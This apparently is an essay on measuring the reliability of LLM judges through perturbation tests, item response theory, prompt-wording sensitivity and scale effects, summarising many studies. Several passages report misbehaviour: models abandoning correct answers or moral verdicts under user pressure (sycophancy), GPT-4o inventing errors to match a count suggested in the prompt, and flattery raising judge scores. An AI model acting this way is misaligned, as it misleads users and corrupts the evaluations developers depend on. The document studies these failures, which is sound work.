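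- Opus 5 might have accepted impossible beams to avoid throwing away the three valid answers. If so, it should have rejected more beams when the prompt requested fewer valid answers. In fact it rejected 14 of 20 when the impossible quantity was the only one requested, and 18 of 20 when there were three valid answers as well.
- On the original beams, clearer instructions for declining raised the number rejected from 3 to 10 of 20, and a separate status for each quantity raised it to 14. On new designs, the separate status had no consistent advantage over the clearer instructions.

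Another prompt offered one point for a correct answer, minus nine for a wrong one and zero for "cannot solve". On disks, Opus 4.8 went from rejecting 5 of the 18 impossible problems to rejecting all 18, with no false alarms. Haiku 5.5 rejected 18 of 20 impossible beams, up from 7, but it also rejected 16 of 20 possible ones, up from none. Its d′ fell from about 1.6 to 0.4, so the prompt made it more willing to decline but much worse at telling possible beams from impossible ones.

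These models were solving problems rather than grading them, but the dependence on the question matters for judges too. A threshold measured with the question "Does this summary contain a false statement?" might not apply when the judge is deployed with a prompt that asks for a score, an explanation and suggestions for improvement. If the judge will use a long rubric, the test should use the same rubric and output format. If the direct question gives a much lower threshold, a developer could ask it separately before requesting the full assessment, as Yang and Wang suggest for engineering software. They note that this remedy also needs testing, including on sound designs it might reject.

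### The smallest noticeable difference

The thresholds so far start from a clean text, but in training a judge often has to compare two flawed texts, because most candidate answers contain some mistakes. For these comparisons, the relevant measure is the just-noticeable difference, the smallest additional change the judge can detect from a given starting point.

Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models*, measured the smallest changes that models accepting both images and text can detect. They made 489,000 altered versions of about 21,600 images, with graded changes such as blur, lower contrast, added noise or a different camera angle. The model compares the original with increasingly distorted versions until it reports a difference. To reduce accidental detections, a detection counts only if the model also reports a difference at the next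 two levels and its explanation agrees with its answer. The image at the detected level then becomes the new reference, and the search continues.

In a preliminary study of contrast with 50 levels of distortion, people could see a difference from about level 6. Sixteen open models were asked whether there was a noticeable difference. On average, they answered "yes" in only 9% of comparisons in the mildest range and about 17% between levels 30 and 40. In the main study, Chen and colleagues compared models with 12 human participants and concluded that even the leading models, including GPT-4o, performed far worse. Newer models have since replaced all of those tested, so these results don't show how current models perform.

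One result shows why a false-alarm rate is needed. In the mildest range, below the level where people noticed anything, the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B reported a difference in 75% of comparisons. Chen and colleagues describe it as extremely sensitive, but it may just tend to answer "yes", and only comparisons of identical images could settle this. Requiring three detections in a row gives little protection against such a tendency. A model that answers "yes" at random 75% of the time will pass this check at the first level in 0.75³, or 42%, of cases, compared with 0.1% for a model that does so 10% of the time.

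The human results roughly followed Weber's law of proportional changes. People needed another 3.65 levels to see a difference from level 5, but only 1.37 to see a difference from level 40. Each level lowers the contrast setting by the same amount, so one level is a larger share of the contrast that remains at level 40. In both cases, people noticed a reduction of about 7 to 9% in the setting.

To test a text judge, the tester can compare two copies of an answer that start with the same number of false statements, such as zero, four or eight, and add errors to one copy until the judge reliably prefers the other. If the judge needs one extra error when the copies start with zero but four when they start with eight, it can identify a nearly perfect answer but will be much worse at choosing between two poor ones.

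## Measuring the judge with varied items and prompts

In the tests so far, the tester damages a text and therefore knows which version is worse. In most collections of texts, nobody knows in advance which ones are better. Examiners have the same problem with the difficulty of new exam questions, and they estimate it from the students' answers. Similarly, a tester can use a judge's scores for many texts under several prompts to estimate how good each text is, how strict the judge is, and how well its scores separate good texts from bad ones.

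### The graded response model

Item response theory is the part of psychometrics that makes such estimates. For scores on an ordered scale, a standard choice is the graded response model:

P(Y ≥ k) = logistic(a(θ − b_k))

Y is the judge's score and θ is the quality of the text, measured in standard deviations from the average text. The threshold b_k is the quality at which the judge gives a score of k or more half the time. The discrimination, a, sets how steeply the probability of such a score rises with quality. The curve has the same shape as a psychometric function, but the tester estimates θ from the scores instead of choosing a dose.

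Suppose a judge has a = 2 and thresholds of −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 for the scores 2 to 5. The bridge summary is one standard deviation better than the average text, so θ = 1.

| Score k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a(θ − b_k) | – | 5 | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| Chance of k or more | 100% | 99% | 95% | 73% | 27% |
| Chance of exactly k | 1% | 4% | 22% | 46% | 27% |

Each figure in the bottom row is the figure directly above it minus the next figure in that upper row. The summary will most often get a 4, and its average score is 3.9. Raising every threshold by one unit would make the judge stricter and lower the average to 3.0. Lowering a to 0.5 instead would reduce this summary's average to 3.5 and raise the average for a poor summary with θ = −1 from 2.1 to 2.5, so the judge would separate the two less clearly.

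### Three small changes to the prompt

In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues applied this model to seven judges. The judges scored the same texts and images with an original prompt and three altered copies. One copy had typos in five important words, one had three extra line breaks, and one replaced five verbs or adjectives with synonyms, such as "assess" for "evaluate". In the model, each prompt had its own discrimination and thresholds, but the quality of a text or image was the same under all four.

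The first phase of the study examines consistency without human labels, using two measures. For the first, C_V, the researchers took the texts that received the same score and calculated how much their estimated quality varied. They averaged this variance over the scores, repeated the calculation for each prompt, and divided the standard deviation of the four results by their mean. They accepted values up to 0.1. The second measure is the marginal reliability:

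ρ = variance of the quality estimates / (variance of the quality estimates + average uncertainty of an estimate)

The uncertainty is also a variance, and the researchers required ρ to be at least 0.7.

The judges were Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, two Qwen3 models and two Llama 4 models, all since replaced by newer ones. None met both standards on every criterion. GPT-4o met them on 6 of 14 text criteria, such as the relevance of a summary. No judge met them on any of the six image criteria, where C_V ranged from 0.16 to 1.32. More detailed instructions often helped. GPT-4o's C_V for the naturalness of dialogue fell from 0.28 to 0.10 with fuller definitions, and to 0.01 when the prompt also asked for reasoning.

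Scores can change even when C_V is low. If a typo lowered every score by one point, and no text was already at the bottom of the scale, the same texts would still be grouped together and C_V would be zero. The tester should therefore also compare the thresholds, which would all have moved.

In the second phase, Choi and colleagues compared the judges' quality estimates with estimates from human scores. One measure compares the gap between the best-rated and worst-rated texts for the judge with the same gap for people. Another measures the distance between the two distributions of quality estimates. The judges' estimates for text generally rose with the human scores, with modest correlations of 0.2 to 0.5, but the correlations for images were close to zero. The researchers conclude that rescaling might correct the text scores, but that the image judges may be assessing something different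 from what people assess. The distance between distributions is a poor test of leniency, because the model centres both sets of estimates near zero and leniency shows up in the thresholds instead.

### Three reliability figures that mislead

Choi and colleagues interpret a ρ below 0.7 as a sign that a model lacks the basic ability to judge. Zhu objects that ρ also depends on the texts. If the texts are all about equally good, ρ will be low even for an excellent judge, because there is little variation in quality to measure. This may explain why all seven judges had a ρ between 0.34 and 0.53 for whether a line of dialogue was understandable, since most of the lines may have been understandable.

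Zhu's main argument concerns three older statistics that need only one set of scores and no correct answers. In the test, Claude Haiku 4.5 checked short science answers against ten-point checklists. Zhu had constructed the answers, so the correct verdicts were known. Haiku got 4.7% of the verdicts wrong across the 180 answers with readable results. Zhu then calculated each statistic twice, once from Haiku's verdicts and once from the correct ones.

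KR-20 measures whether the points on a checklist tend to go together:

KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × (1 − Σp(1 − p)/V)

K is the number of points, p is the share of answers that meet a given point, and V is the variance of the total scores. Suppose a judge that never errs checks four answers against two points. If two answers meet both points and two meet neither, KR-20 is 1. If one answer meets both, one only the first, one only the second, and one neither, KR-20 is 0, even though the judge still makes no errors. In Zhu's data, KR-20 was 0.522 for Haiku's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones. In a simulation with Haiku's error rate, changing only how much the answers varied in quality moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68.

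The dependability index, Φ(λ), looks like the probability of a correct pass or fail decision, but it compares squared distances from the pass mark λ:

Φ(λ) = (σ² + (μ − λ)²) / (σ² + (μ − λ)² + error variance)

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of answer quality, measured as the proportion of points met. The error variance includes variation due to which points happen to be on the checklist. With μ = 0.5 and both variances at 0.025, a perfect judge has a Φ(λ) of 0.50 at a pass mark of 0.5 and 0.72 at a pass mark of 0.7, even though all its decisions are correct. Across four pass marks, Haiku made the right decision for 90 to 96% of answers, while its Φ(λ) ranged from 0.52 to 0.74.

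Livingston–Lewis accuracy estimates the probability of correct classification, but it treats the checklist as a sample from a larger set of possible points. Suppose an answer meets 60% of all possible points, and the pass mark is five out of ten. The answer will meet four or fewer points on about 17% of random ten-point checklists. A perfect judge correctly fails it on those checklists, but Livingston–Lewis counts these verdicts as errors. At a pass mark of five, the correct verdicts in Zhu's data had a Livingston–Lewis accuracy of only 0.78, slightly lower than Haiku's 0.81.

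A tester needs correct labels or several prompts to learn about the judge itself. Using labels, Zhu found that Haiku accepted 10.4% of the points missing from an answer and rejected only 0.1% of those present. These error rates are much more useful than a reliability coefficient because they show that Haiku will pass too many answers.

### Asking the same question in different words

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested how wording affects a larger group of 25 judges, using 880 items with human labels. Each judge sees every item four times, twice with one instruction and twice with an equivalent one. For example, one instruction asks whether a statement is factually correct and the other asks whether it is accurate. The result is the agreement rate between the two wordings minus the agreement rate when the wording stays the same, so ordinary randomness doesn't count as sensitivity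 to wording.

| Task | Average change in agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Rate the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5 | −18.1 |
| Decide whether a statement is true | −5.7 |
| Choose the better of two responses | −4.5 |
| Choose the more relevant of two passages | −3.4 |

Related models probably share weaknesses, so Bellibatlu and colleagues also grouped the judges by developer. With this grouping, only the first two losses were clearly larger than 2 points, the smallest change they considered important. Much of the coherence result comes from the five-point scale, which gives a judge more ways to be inconsistent. When they reduced the ratings to "high" (4 or 5) and "low", the coherence loss shrank to 7.4 points.

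A small loss of agreement when the wording changes can be misleading if the judge is already inconsistent. One DeepSeek judge gave the same coherence rating in 63.0% of cases when the wording was identical and in 62.8% when it varied. The difference is almost zero only because the judge's ratings were already so unstable. The researchers therefore excluded from their averages any result where a judge agreed with itself less than 90% of the time. The software around the model also matters. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 20.6 points on coherence when called directly and only 12.4 points inside an agent program, but its agreement across wordings was lower in the agent program, at 56% compared with 79%.

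An earlier version of JudgeSense contained a faulty instruction that reversed the meaning of the labels. Under most instructions, "yes" meant that a text was accurate, but this one asked whether the text contained errors, so "no" meant that it was accurate. The benchmark therefore recorded a disagreement even when a judge answered both versions correctly. Bellibatlu and colleagues noticed that this rate of disagreement was nearly the same for every judge, which pointed to the benchmark as the cause. They have withdrawn the data, including their figure for how much inconsistency the reversed labels caused, so there is no valid estimate. The current version has no reversed labels. A tester who reverses a question on purpose, to measure a preference for "no", has to convert the answers to a common meaning before comparing them.

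The form of the scale can also change the result. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) reports that changing only the numerical scale altered judges' scores, even after the scores were converted to a common range. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that the order of the grades in a rubric, their labels and the reference answer also affected scores. It recommends listing the grades from highest to lowest, or labelling them with letters or Roman numerals, and supplying a reference answer that deserves full marks.

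### A suggested number of errors

Stating in the prompt how many errors a text contains can distort the result far more than replacing a word with a synonym. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, gave six models 123 essay passages with three to seven language errors each. One prompt overstated the number of errors by two and another understated it by two, a difference of four. Between these prompts, the number of errors reported by the two GPT and two Claude models changed by 3.3 to 3.7 on average. The number reported by the two Gemini models changed by only 0.1 to 0.2, but they were not better at counting, since they reported two to three errors too few under every prompt.

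In one case, GPT-4o found one of four errors when the prompt didn't give the number of errors. When the prompt said there were six, it reported the same error and five that didn't exist. In a second experiment, the models also had to correct the passages. Giving them the correct number raised their average score for counting errors by 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, but raised their score for making the right corrections by only 0.04.

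A prompt that reveals the number of errors in a text could produce a perfect dose-response curve from a judge that finds almost none of them. If the prompt for a summary with four false statements says "find the four errors", the judge may report four errors whatever the text contains. Even a form with five numbered spaces for errors might suggest a number. The prompt should never reveal the dose, and the tester should check which errors the judge found as well as how many.

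### Rating items by what they demand

Another way to find where a judge fails is to rate each item by the abilities it requires. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) provides 18 rubrics for this, each running from 0 to 5 or more. The rubrics cover abilities such as logical reasoning, kinds of knowledge such as natural science, and other sources of difficulty such as the amount of work. For example, a puzzle about where someone will look for a marble that was moved while she was away may require level 4 in understanding other minds and level 0 in quantitative reasoning.

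A language model applied the rubrics to 16,108 items from 63 tasks, and the researchers checked its ratings against people's. They then ran 15 models on the items and plotted each model's success rate against the level of each demand. Each curve shows roughly the highest level the model can handle. If a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, it will probably fail an item that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the item demands 4 on the second scale and the model's ability there is only 2. Such predictions worked better on unfamiliar tasks than predictions from the item's text alone.

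One of the scales measures volume, because a task can be hard just by being long. A model that gets each simple sum right 95% of the time will get ten in a row right only 60% of the time. The same problem affects a judge that must check every claim in a long report.

Zhou and colleagues tested models that answer questions, but a tester could apply the scales to judging. Suppose a judge catches 90% of false statements in summaries that require everyday knowledge and 50% in summaries that require specialist medical knowledge. The drop suggests that the judge lacks medical knowledge, but the medical summaries may also be longer, contain more jargon and have subtler errors. A perturbation test avoids this problem because two versions of the bridge summary differ only in what the tester changed. The demand scales can cover a much wider range of texts, so they are good for choosing where to run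 a perturbation test. The tester can then insert one false statement into summaries at each level of knowledge, and include copies that supply the specialist facts. If detection recovers when the judge has the facts, missing knowledge is a likely cause.

### What happens when the judge is upgraded

Developers often replace a judge when a newer model comes out. In a July 2026 audit, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang tested whether this makes the verdicts more accurate. They compared four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model on four sets of human judgments.

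Only two of the 18 steps from one model to the next brought a significant gain after correction for multiple tests. Both gains came from moving from the smallest Qwen3 model to the second smallest, which raised accuracy from 46% to 62% on a test of instruction-following. None of the MiniMax upgrades made a significant difference. On another dataset, the largest Qwen3 model was right 77% of the time and the smallest 78%. More accurate judges changed their verdicts less often when the answers swapped places, but the newest MiniMax model still did so in 14.7% of cases. Taking a majority vote over repeated calls hardly helped, because a judge tends to repeat its mistakes. With the smallest Qwen3 model, using five votes raised accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%.

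Upgrading a judge can also change its scores in ways that accuracy doesn't show. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compares how old and new versions of three open models score research proposals, and identifies three kinds of change. The new judge may be stricter or more lenient overall, rank the proposals differently, or stop distinguishing between them. Qwen 3.6 differed from Qwen 3.5 mainly in being more lenient, by about 0.3 standard deviations. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, so no single adjustment for strictness can correct its scores.

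Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote specific comments on each one, and when asked only to list defects, it listed more for the flawed proposals. The problem was turning its assessment into a number. A reworded prompt restored some variation in the scores, and the same model had no such problem with code reviews. After the upgrade, 59% of the proposals in the top 30% were different. Much of this was noise, since scoring the proposals twice with the same version also changed which ones made the top 30%. The upgrade itself added about 14 percentage points.

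Zhang and Yang recommend a trial of about 200 calls on clean, flawed and ordinary texts before switching judges. The tester first checks whether the scores still vary, then whether the ranking has changed, and then whether the judge has become stricter or more lenient. Converting the new scores to the old scale can fix only a change in strictness. A small trial may underestimate that change. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4 on the 48 trial proposals and 0.73 on the larger set.

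### Whether sensitivity reveals a wrong verdict

A judge's average sensitivity doesn't identify which of its verdicts are wrong. If verdicts that change under a harmless perturbation were also more likely to be wrong, people could review only those. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, October 2026) includes this idea in SCUR, a risk score for the majority verdict of a panel of judges. SCUR combines how uncertain the panel is, how far each judge departs from what the others' verdicts would predict, and how sensitive the verdict is to changes such as swapping the answers or using a stricter rubric.

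On all five benchmarks, SCUR was better than four simpler uncertainty measures at ranking wrong verdicts as riskier than correct ones. On Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between answers, the panel was wrong in 34% of cases. Among the half that SCUR rated safest, the panel was wrong in 19.5%, compared with 22% for the best simpler measure. Given a random wrong verdict and a random correct one, SCUR rates the wrong one as riskier about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. SCUR can therefore help decide which verdicts to review first, but many errors remain among those it rates as safe.

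Sensitivity can show problems that a vote count misses. In one Chatbot Arena case, the judges unanimously chose the answer that people had rejected, and sensitivity was at its maximum. But Ba and colleagues did not test how well sensitivity works alone. It was available on only three of the five benchmarks, and SCUR also beat the simpler measures on the two without it.

Their sensitivity signal also doesn't record whether a particular verdict changed, because it takes the average effect of each perturbation over many items and calculates how much that effect would move a preference of the estimated strength. Two items with the same estimated preferences therefore get the same sensitivity, even if swapping the answers reversed the verdict on only one. A direct test would count how often each verdict changes under harmless perturbations, then compare the error rates of stable and unstable verdicts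 that the judge gave with equal confidence.

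## How a response curve can mislead

A tester can run every control, rule out faulty relations and still misread the results. If random typos change 10% of a judge's verdicts, for example, the tester can't tell from that figure alone whether the judge has become harsher, more lenient or just less consistent.

### Which way the verdicts change

Ryu and colleagues examined the direction of such changes in judges that look for social bias. They built a benchmark called FABLE from 42 questions that invite a stereotype. One question describes two employees on a double shift, says that one was exhausted by noon, and asks who lacked the stamina. They put 91 pairs of names into each question, for a total of 3,822 items, and had a model answer them. A judge then decided whether each answer favoured the first person, the second or neither. The researchers count a verdict for either person as a finding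 of bias.

They damaged the answers with typos, informal spelling ("u" for "you"), missing punctuation and capitals, informal spelling with particles from several varieties of English, and a combination of the first three. Each kind of noise had five settings from 0.1 to 1.0, and they consider 0.3 the closest to what people really write. At that setting, the share of verdicts that differed from the judge's own verdict on the clean answer ranged from 0.7% for Gemma 4 12B with missing punctuation to 12.3% for Llama-3.1-8B with combined noise. These are the results for typos at 0.3:

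| Judge | Verdicts changed | Neutral to biased | Biased to neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.7% | 240 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.0% | 112 | 20 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 1.2% | 31 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.7% | 30 | 24 |

The other changes switched from one person to the other. The typos raised the share of answers in which Llama found bias from 44.7% to 50.9%. Anyone using Llama to compare two internet forums could therefore find more bias in the one with worse spelling.

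Reporting only the share of biased verdicts has the opposite weakness, because it can hide how many verdicts changed. With combined noise at 0.3, GPT-5.4 changed 28 verdicts from neutral to biased, 38 from biased to neutral and 13 from one person to the other. The number of biased verdicts fell by only 10, although 79 verdicts changed. A tester can avoid both problems by tabulating the verdicts before and after the change at every dose.

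The ratio of 240 to 2, or 120 to 1, is the most striking figure in the study, but it is not very stable. One more change to neutral would have cut it to 80 to 1. When Ryu and colleagues applied combined noise to Llama's texts four times, garbling different words each time, the ratio varied between 68 and infinity, while the number of new findings of bias varied only between 253 and 288. The imbalance itself is well supported. Llama started with somewhat more neutral verdicts than biased ones, but the typos changed 11% of the neutral verdicts and only 0.1% of the biased ones. A few odd questions can't explain the imbalance either, because with combined noise the new findings of bias outnumbered the lost ones on 41 of the 42 questions.

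Ryu and colleagues suggest that a judge must read the whole answer to reach a neutral verdict, but may need only one legible fragment to pick a person. Position bias could also explain much of Llama's result. On clean answers, Llama picked the second person about twice as often as the first, and with combined noise, 258 of its 288 new findings of bias were for the second person. It may default to the second person when the text is hard to read. Ryu and colleagues note that noise seems to amplify this preference, but they did not swap the names to measure it. Qwen3's new findings were more evenly divided, 106 to 72, so position is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

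FABLE measures stability rather than correctness. It did not check whether the clean verdicts were right, or whether the person a judge picked was the one the stereotype would target. A judge could have missed a bias in the clean text and noticed it in the garbled one, although typos seem unlikely to help.

The same ambiguity affects tests of sycophancy, in which a user disputes a model's answer and the tester counts how often the model changes it. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, point out that this count combines corrections and capitulations. On arithmetic problems with known answers, they found that one model recalculated under pressure and corrected itself, while another gave up correct answers without doing any written work. A tester who knows the right verdicts needs separate curves for changes from wrong to right and from right to wrong.

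### Whether combined noise is worse

Real messages often contain typos, slang and missing punctuation at once. Ryu and colleagues found that combined noise produced up to 2.5 times as many new findings of bias as typos alone. The largest difference was for Qwen3 at the highest setting, with 422 new findings compared with 166. At a setting of 0.3, combined noise produced 1.2 to 1.6 times as many for the three open judges and no increase for GPT-5.4.

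These comparisons use the same setting, but the realised dose still differs. At a setting of 0.3, combined noise altered 47% of the words and typos altered 27%. For moderate damage, Ryu and colleagues' measurements don't support their claim that the number of different kinds of damage matters more than the amount. The table pairs settings with a similar edit distance, which is roughly the share of characters changed. The last column gives the total across the four judges.

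| Noise | Setting | Edit distance | Neutral to biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 0.3 | 0.216 | 413 |
| Combined | 0.1 | 0.237 | 408 |
| Typos | 0.7 | 0.423 | 528 |
| Combined | 0.3 | 0.425 | 530 |
| Typos | 1.0 | 0.506 | 637 |
| Combined | 0.5 | 0.532 | 633 |

In each pair, the two kinds of noise had almost the same effect. If we count altered words instead, combined noise has the larger effect, but only by about 10% over most of this range. It may have an additional effect at high doses. Combined noise at 0.7 altered about as many words as typos at 1.0 (79% and 76%), but produced 839 new findings of bias, compared with 637 for typos.

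The advice to include combined noise in a test is still good, because a tester who tries only typos at 0.3 will underestimate the effect of messier text. But to claim that one kind of damage makes another worse, the tester has to compare them at equal realised doses, preferably in more than one unit.

### Curves with unexpected shapes

Some features do have a steadily increasing effect. In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had nine models choose treatments for patients with sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis or fibromyalgia. The researchers replaced neutral phrases in the patient's notes with stigmatising ones without changing the medical facts. For example, a patient who "still has 10/10 pain" became one who "is insisting" on it. The most dismissive treatment scored 0, two intermediate ones scored 50 and the most comprehensive scored 100. A single stigmatising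 phrase lowered the scores significantly, and they kept falling as more phrases were added, up to seven.

Huang and colleagues tested the relation between dose and score change with a Pearson correlation, which gives little information about the shape of the curve. Suppose one, four and seven phrases lower the score by 10, 11 and 12 points. The correlation is −1, the same as for drops of 1, 4 and 7 points. Removing half of the phrases from a hospital's records would help little in the first case, because one phrase causes most of the drop, but would remove half of the harm in the second. Including the neutral notes, where the change is zero, helps to distinguish the two cases, since the first correlation weakens to −0.74 and the second stays at −1. Plotting the average change at each dose would make the difference obvious.

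Huang and Zhang found that a user's influence on a model did not grow steadily with the confidence the user expressed, though one might expect it to. In their test, a model judged whether an action was wrong in 240 short moral stories, and a user then asserted the opposite with one of three degrees of confidence. In the control, they replayed the same conversation without the user's remark. Someone who had treated confidence as the dose and fitted a slope could have missed much of the effect.

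The type of remark also mattered. GPT-5-mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often than in the control when the user stated a fairly confident opinion, but only 5 points more often when the user mildly questioned the answer without giving an opinion. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13 and 22 points. Across the models, rankings under the two types of remark had a correlation of about zero. A scale that started with mild questions and ended with firm opinions would therefore mix two features, and its curve could rise for one model and fall for another.

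A smooth average curve can also hide sudden jumps in detection on individual texts. If a judge's thresholds for five summaries are one, two, three, four and five errors, its average detection rate rises by a steady 20 points per error, even though each summary goes from never detected to always detected in one step. A judge's verdicts also change more easily on some texts than on others. On average, Claude Sonnet 5 changed its verdict 25.5 points more often than in the control, but the increase was 92 points on the ten stories where its initial answers were divided and 17.5 points on those where all 21 initial answers agreed. Separate curves for texts on which the judge is certain and uncertain would show this difference, and extra calls on the clean texts would sort them into the two groups.

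Some curves appear to rise and then fall. In *Memory Contagion*, Liu (2026) studied agents that consult a memory of earlier answers. A biased evaluator chose some of the stored answers, favouring either long ones or ones that appealed to authority with phrases such as "studies show". Liu measured how far the agent's answers moved as the share of biased memories rose from 20% to 100%. The effect of length bias increased throughout, but the effect of authority bias peaked at 23.03 at 80% and fell to 16.80 at 100%. Liu suggests that the model may correct itself when every memory has the same bias.

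The peak in the authority curve may not be real. The paper also reports 16.80 as the result of a single exploratory run that Liu could not replicate, so the curve probably comes from that run. In 15 controlled runs, authority bias had no effect. A tester who finds a peak should repeat the doses around it with new texts before looking for a cause.

Detection can nevertheless get worse at higher doses, as it did for two of the judges of mathematical solutions. A slope test can then miss a judge's reaction to errors. Suppose a judge scores the bridge summary 9, 7, 5, 7 and 9 when it contains 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 false statements. The scores fall at first, but the fitted line rises by 0.15 points per error, so the test detects no decline. Comparing each dose with dose zero would show the drop at two errors and the recovery at eight.

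A flat curve can mislead if the lowest dose is already too high. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested whether a judge's earlier verdicts in a conversation affect its next one. Twelve models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a piece of code was ready for use. Each question came either in a new conversation or after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier questions, most of them with the same answer. The earlier answers shifted verdicts by about five percentage points on average, and the shift was the same after 5 questions as after 50. A tester who used only those four doses would see a flat line and might conclude that the history made no difference. The comparison with a new conversation shows that the whole effect arises within the first five questions, and only smaller doses could show where.

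If all versions of a summary in a perturbation test go to the judge in one conversation, the judge's verdicts on the first few may influence the rest. Temkit recommends a new conversation for each item.

### The ends of the scale

On a scale of 1 to 10, a text that already scores 9 can gain only one more point. Suppose flattery raises a judge's underlying estimate of any answer by two points. A mediocre answer rises from 5 to 7, but a good one rises only from 9 to 10. The underlying shift is the same, but a tester who sees only the scores might conclude that flattery helps mediocre answers more. If the good and mediocre answers came from two groups of writers, the judge would appear to treat the groups differently. The lower limit has a similar effect on damaged texts. A summary that scores 2 after four errors can lose only one more point, however many errors the tester adds.

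*LLM GerryMandering* (2026) shows how easily these limits produce an apparent interaction between features. The researchers took data in which the features' effects simply added up, rounded each value to the nearest valid answer and cut off anything beyond the ends of the scale. They then ran a test for interactions that should have had a 5% false-alarm rate, but it detected interactions clearly more often than that in 19 of 20 settings. These interactions are real on the answer scale, as the paper says, but they are not evidence that the model treats any combination of features specially.

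Rounding alone is less of a problem than the limits of the scale, because rounding errors largely cancel over many texts. For example, an underlying change from 7.4 to 7.6 raises the recorded score from 7 to 8, while a larger change from 7.0 to 7.4 leaves it at 7. The limits of the scale can only make a change look smaller, so averaging over more texts doesn't remove this error.

A judge can also avoid part of a scale that the rubric allows. *CoMPASS* (2026) measures how much chatbots encourage users to form one-sided emotional attachments to them. Each effect is the difference in score between conversations that invite such attachment and control conversations. Two judges scored every conversation. Judge A gave the control conversations an average of 0.29, but judge B gave them 1.21 because it rarely used the score of 0. This high baseline made many of the differences shrink or change sign.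 Of 24 effects, one was negative with judge A and eight with judge B. The Claude models were the most affected, because their control scores had been the lowest.

The two judges still ranked the chatbots almost identically, with a correlation of 0.98, so the ranking is a much safer conclusion than the size of any effect. The researchers suspect that judge B applied a clause in the rubric too broadly. A tester could have noticed this in a trial by checking how often each judge used each score.

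The tester can detect a problem with the ends of the scale by reporting the share of texts with the highest and lowest scores at each dose. If many clean texts already score 10, their scores can't rise, so a flat curve is weak evidence that flattery has no effect. A Tobit model can help by treating a 10 as "10 or more" and estimating how far the scores would have moved without the limit. *The As-If Machine* (2026), a study of how personalised scenarios affect people's attitudes to policy risks, compared this model with ordinary regression. On one budget question in its first experiment, fewer than 1% of people chose the highest answer, and the estimated effect was 0.12 with ordinary regression and 0.13 with Tobit. In its second experiment, the scenarios raised the share of highest answers by 7 to 11 percentage points on all seven questions, and the Tobit estimates were larger than the ordinary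 ones. Tobit models usually assume that the underlying values follow a bell curve beyond the limit, which can't be checked directly because those values are never observed.

*Audit tools of the trade* (2026) uses an ordinal model for scores from 1 to 10. Like the graded response model, it estimates where the boundaries between neighbouring scores lie, so the step from 8 to 9 can be larger than the step from 4 to 5. It still assumes that a change in conditions shifts the underlying quantity by the same amount everywhere on the scale.

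The simplest check is to repeat the analysis with texts whose scores have room to rise or fall. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) used this check when testing whether earlier scores influence a judge's own score. Before adjustment, the judges' scores fell more for texts near the maximum of 5, but after adjustment for the model and the type of task, the 95% interval for this relation included zero. Texts away from the maximum still lost 0.23 points on average (interval 0.10 to 0.34), so the ceiling cannot fully explain the drop.

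Such a check can mislead if the tester uses the same scores to sort the texts and to calculate the change. A text that scores 5 partly by luck will probably score lower the next time, even if nothing has changed, so texts near the ceiling will seem to fall more. Using separate calls for sorting and measuring avoids this.

### Missing replies

Judges sometimes give replies that the parser can't turn into a verdict, and many testers leave them out. Suppose a judge checks 100 summaries with eight errors each. It flags 60, passes 20 and gives 20 unreadable replies. The detection rate is 75% if the tester leaves out the unreadable replies, 60% if they count as misses and 80% if they count as detections. A tester looking for the dose with 75% detection could therefore place the threshold at eight errors, above eight or below eight, depending on how they treat these replies.

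In Temkit's study, the parser could not read 7.09% of the replies, most of them from Qwen3 30B and Claude Opus 4.6. The main analysis leaves these replies out. Temkit then recalculated the effect size, which is the average shift in standard deviations, under the two most extreme assumptions about them.

| Treatment of unreadable replies | Effect size |
|---|---|
| Left out | −0.17 |
| Each given the answer that most reduces the effect | −0.025 |
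| Each given the answer that most increases the effect | −0.32 |

With one reply in fourteen unreadable, the largest possible effect is thus about 13 times the smallest. The true effect is probably closer to the middle of that range, since the unreadable replies are unlikely to lean so consistently one way. The effect has the same sign across the whole range, but any claim about its size depends heavily on the unreadable replies.

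A negative value in Temkit's formula means that the model moved away from its earlier answers, but the paper describes the negative result as a move towards them. The comparison of sizes still holds, but anyone using the data should recompute the direction from the replies.

The parser also affected which replies could be read. An earlier version recognised "no" more readily than "yes", which distorted the baseline. When Temkit applied a corrected parser to the same 75,898 replies, the measured effect grew from −0.14 to −0.17. A tester should therefore store the full replies, read a sample of those the parser rejected, and apply any new parser to every dose.

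Leaving out unreadable replies can also make a judge look more accurate than it is. In Zhu's test of Claude Haiku 4.5, 30 of the 210 replies were unreadable. At a pass mark of four points, the judge made the right decision on 96.1% of the answers with readable verdicts. That figure falls to 86.2% if unreadable replies count as rejections and to 82.4% if they count as errors. The unreadable replies were clustered. Two of the 15 questions had no readable verdicts on any of their 14 answers each, so the 96.1% figure excludes those questions entirely.

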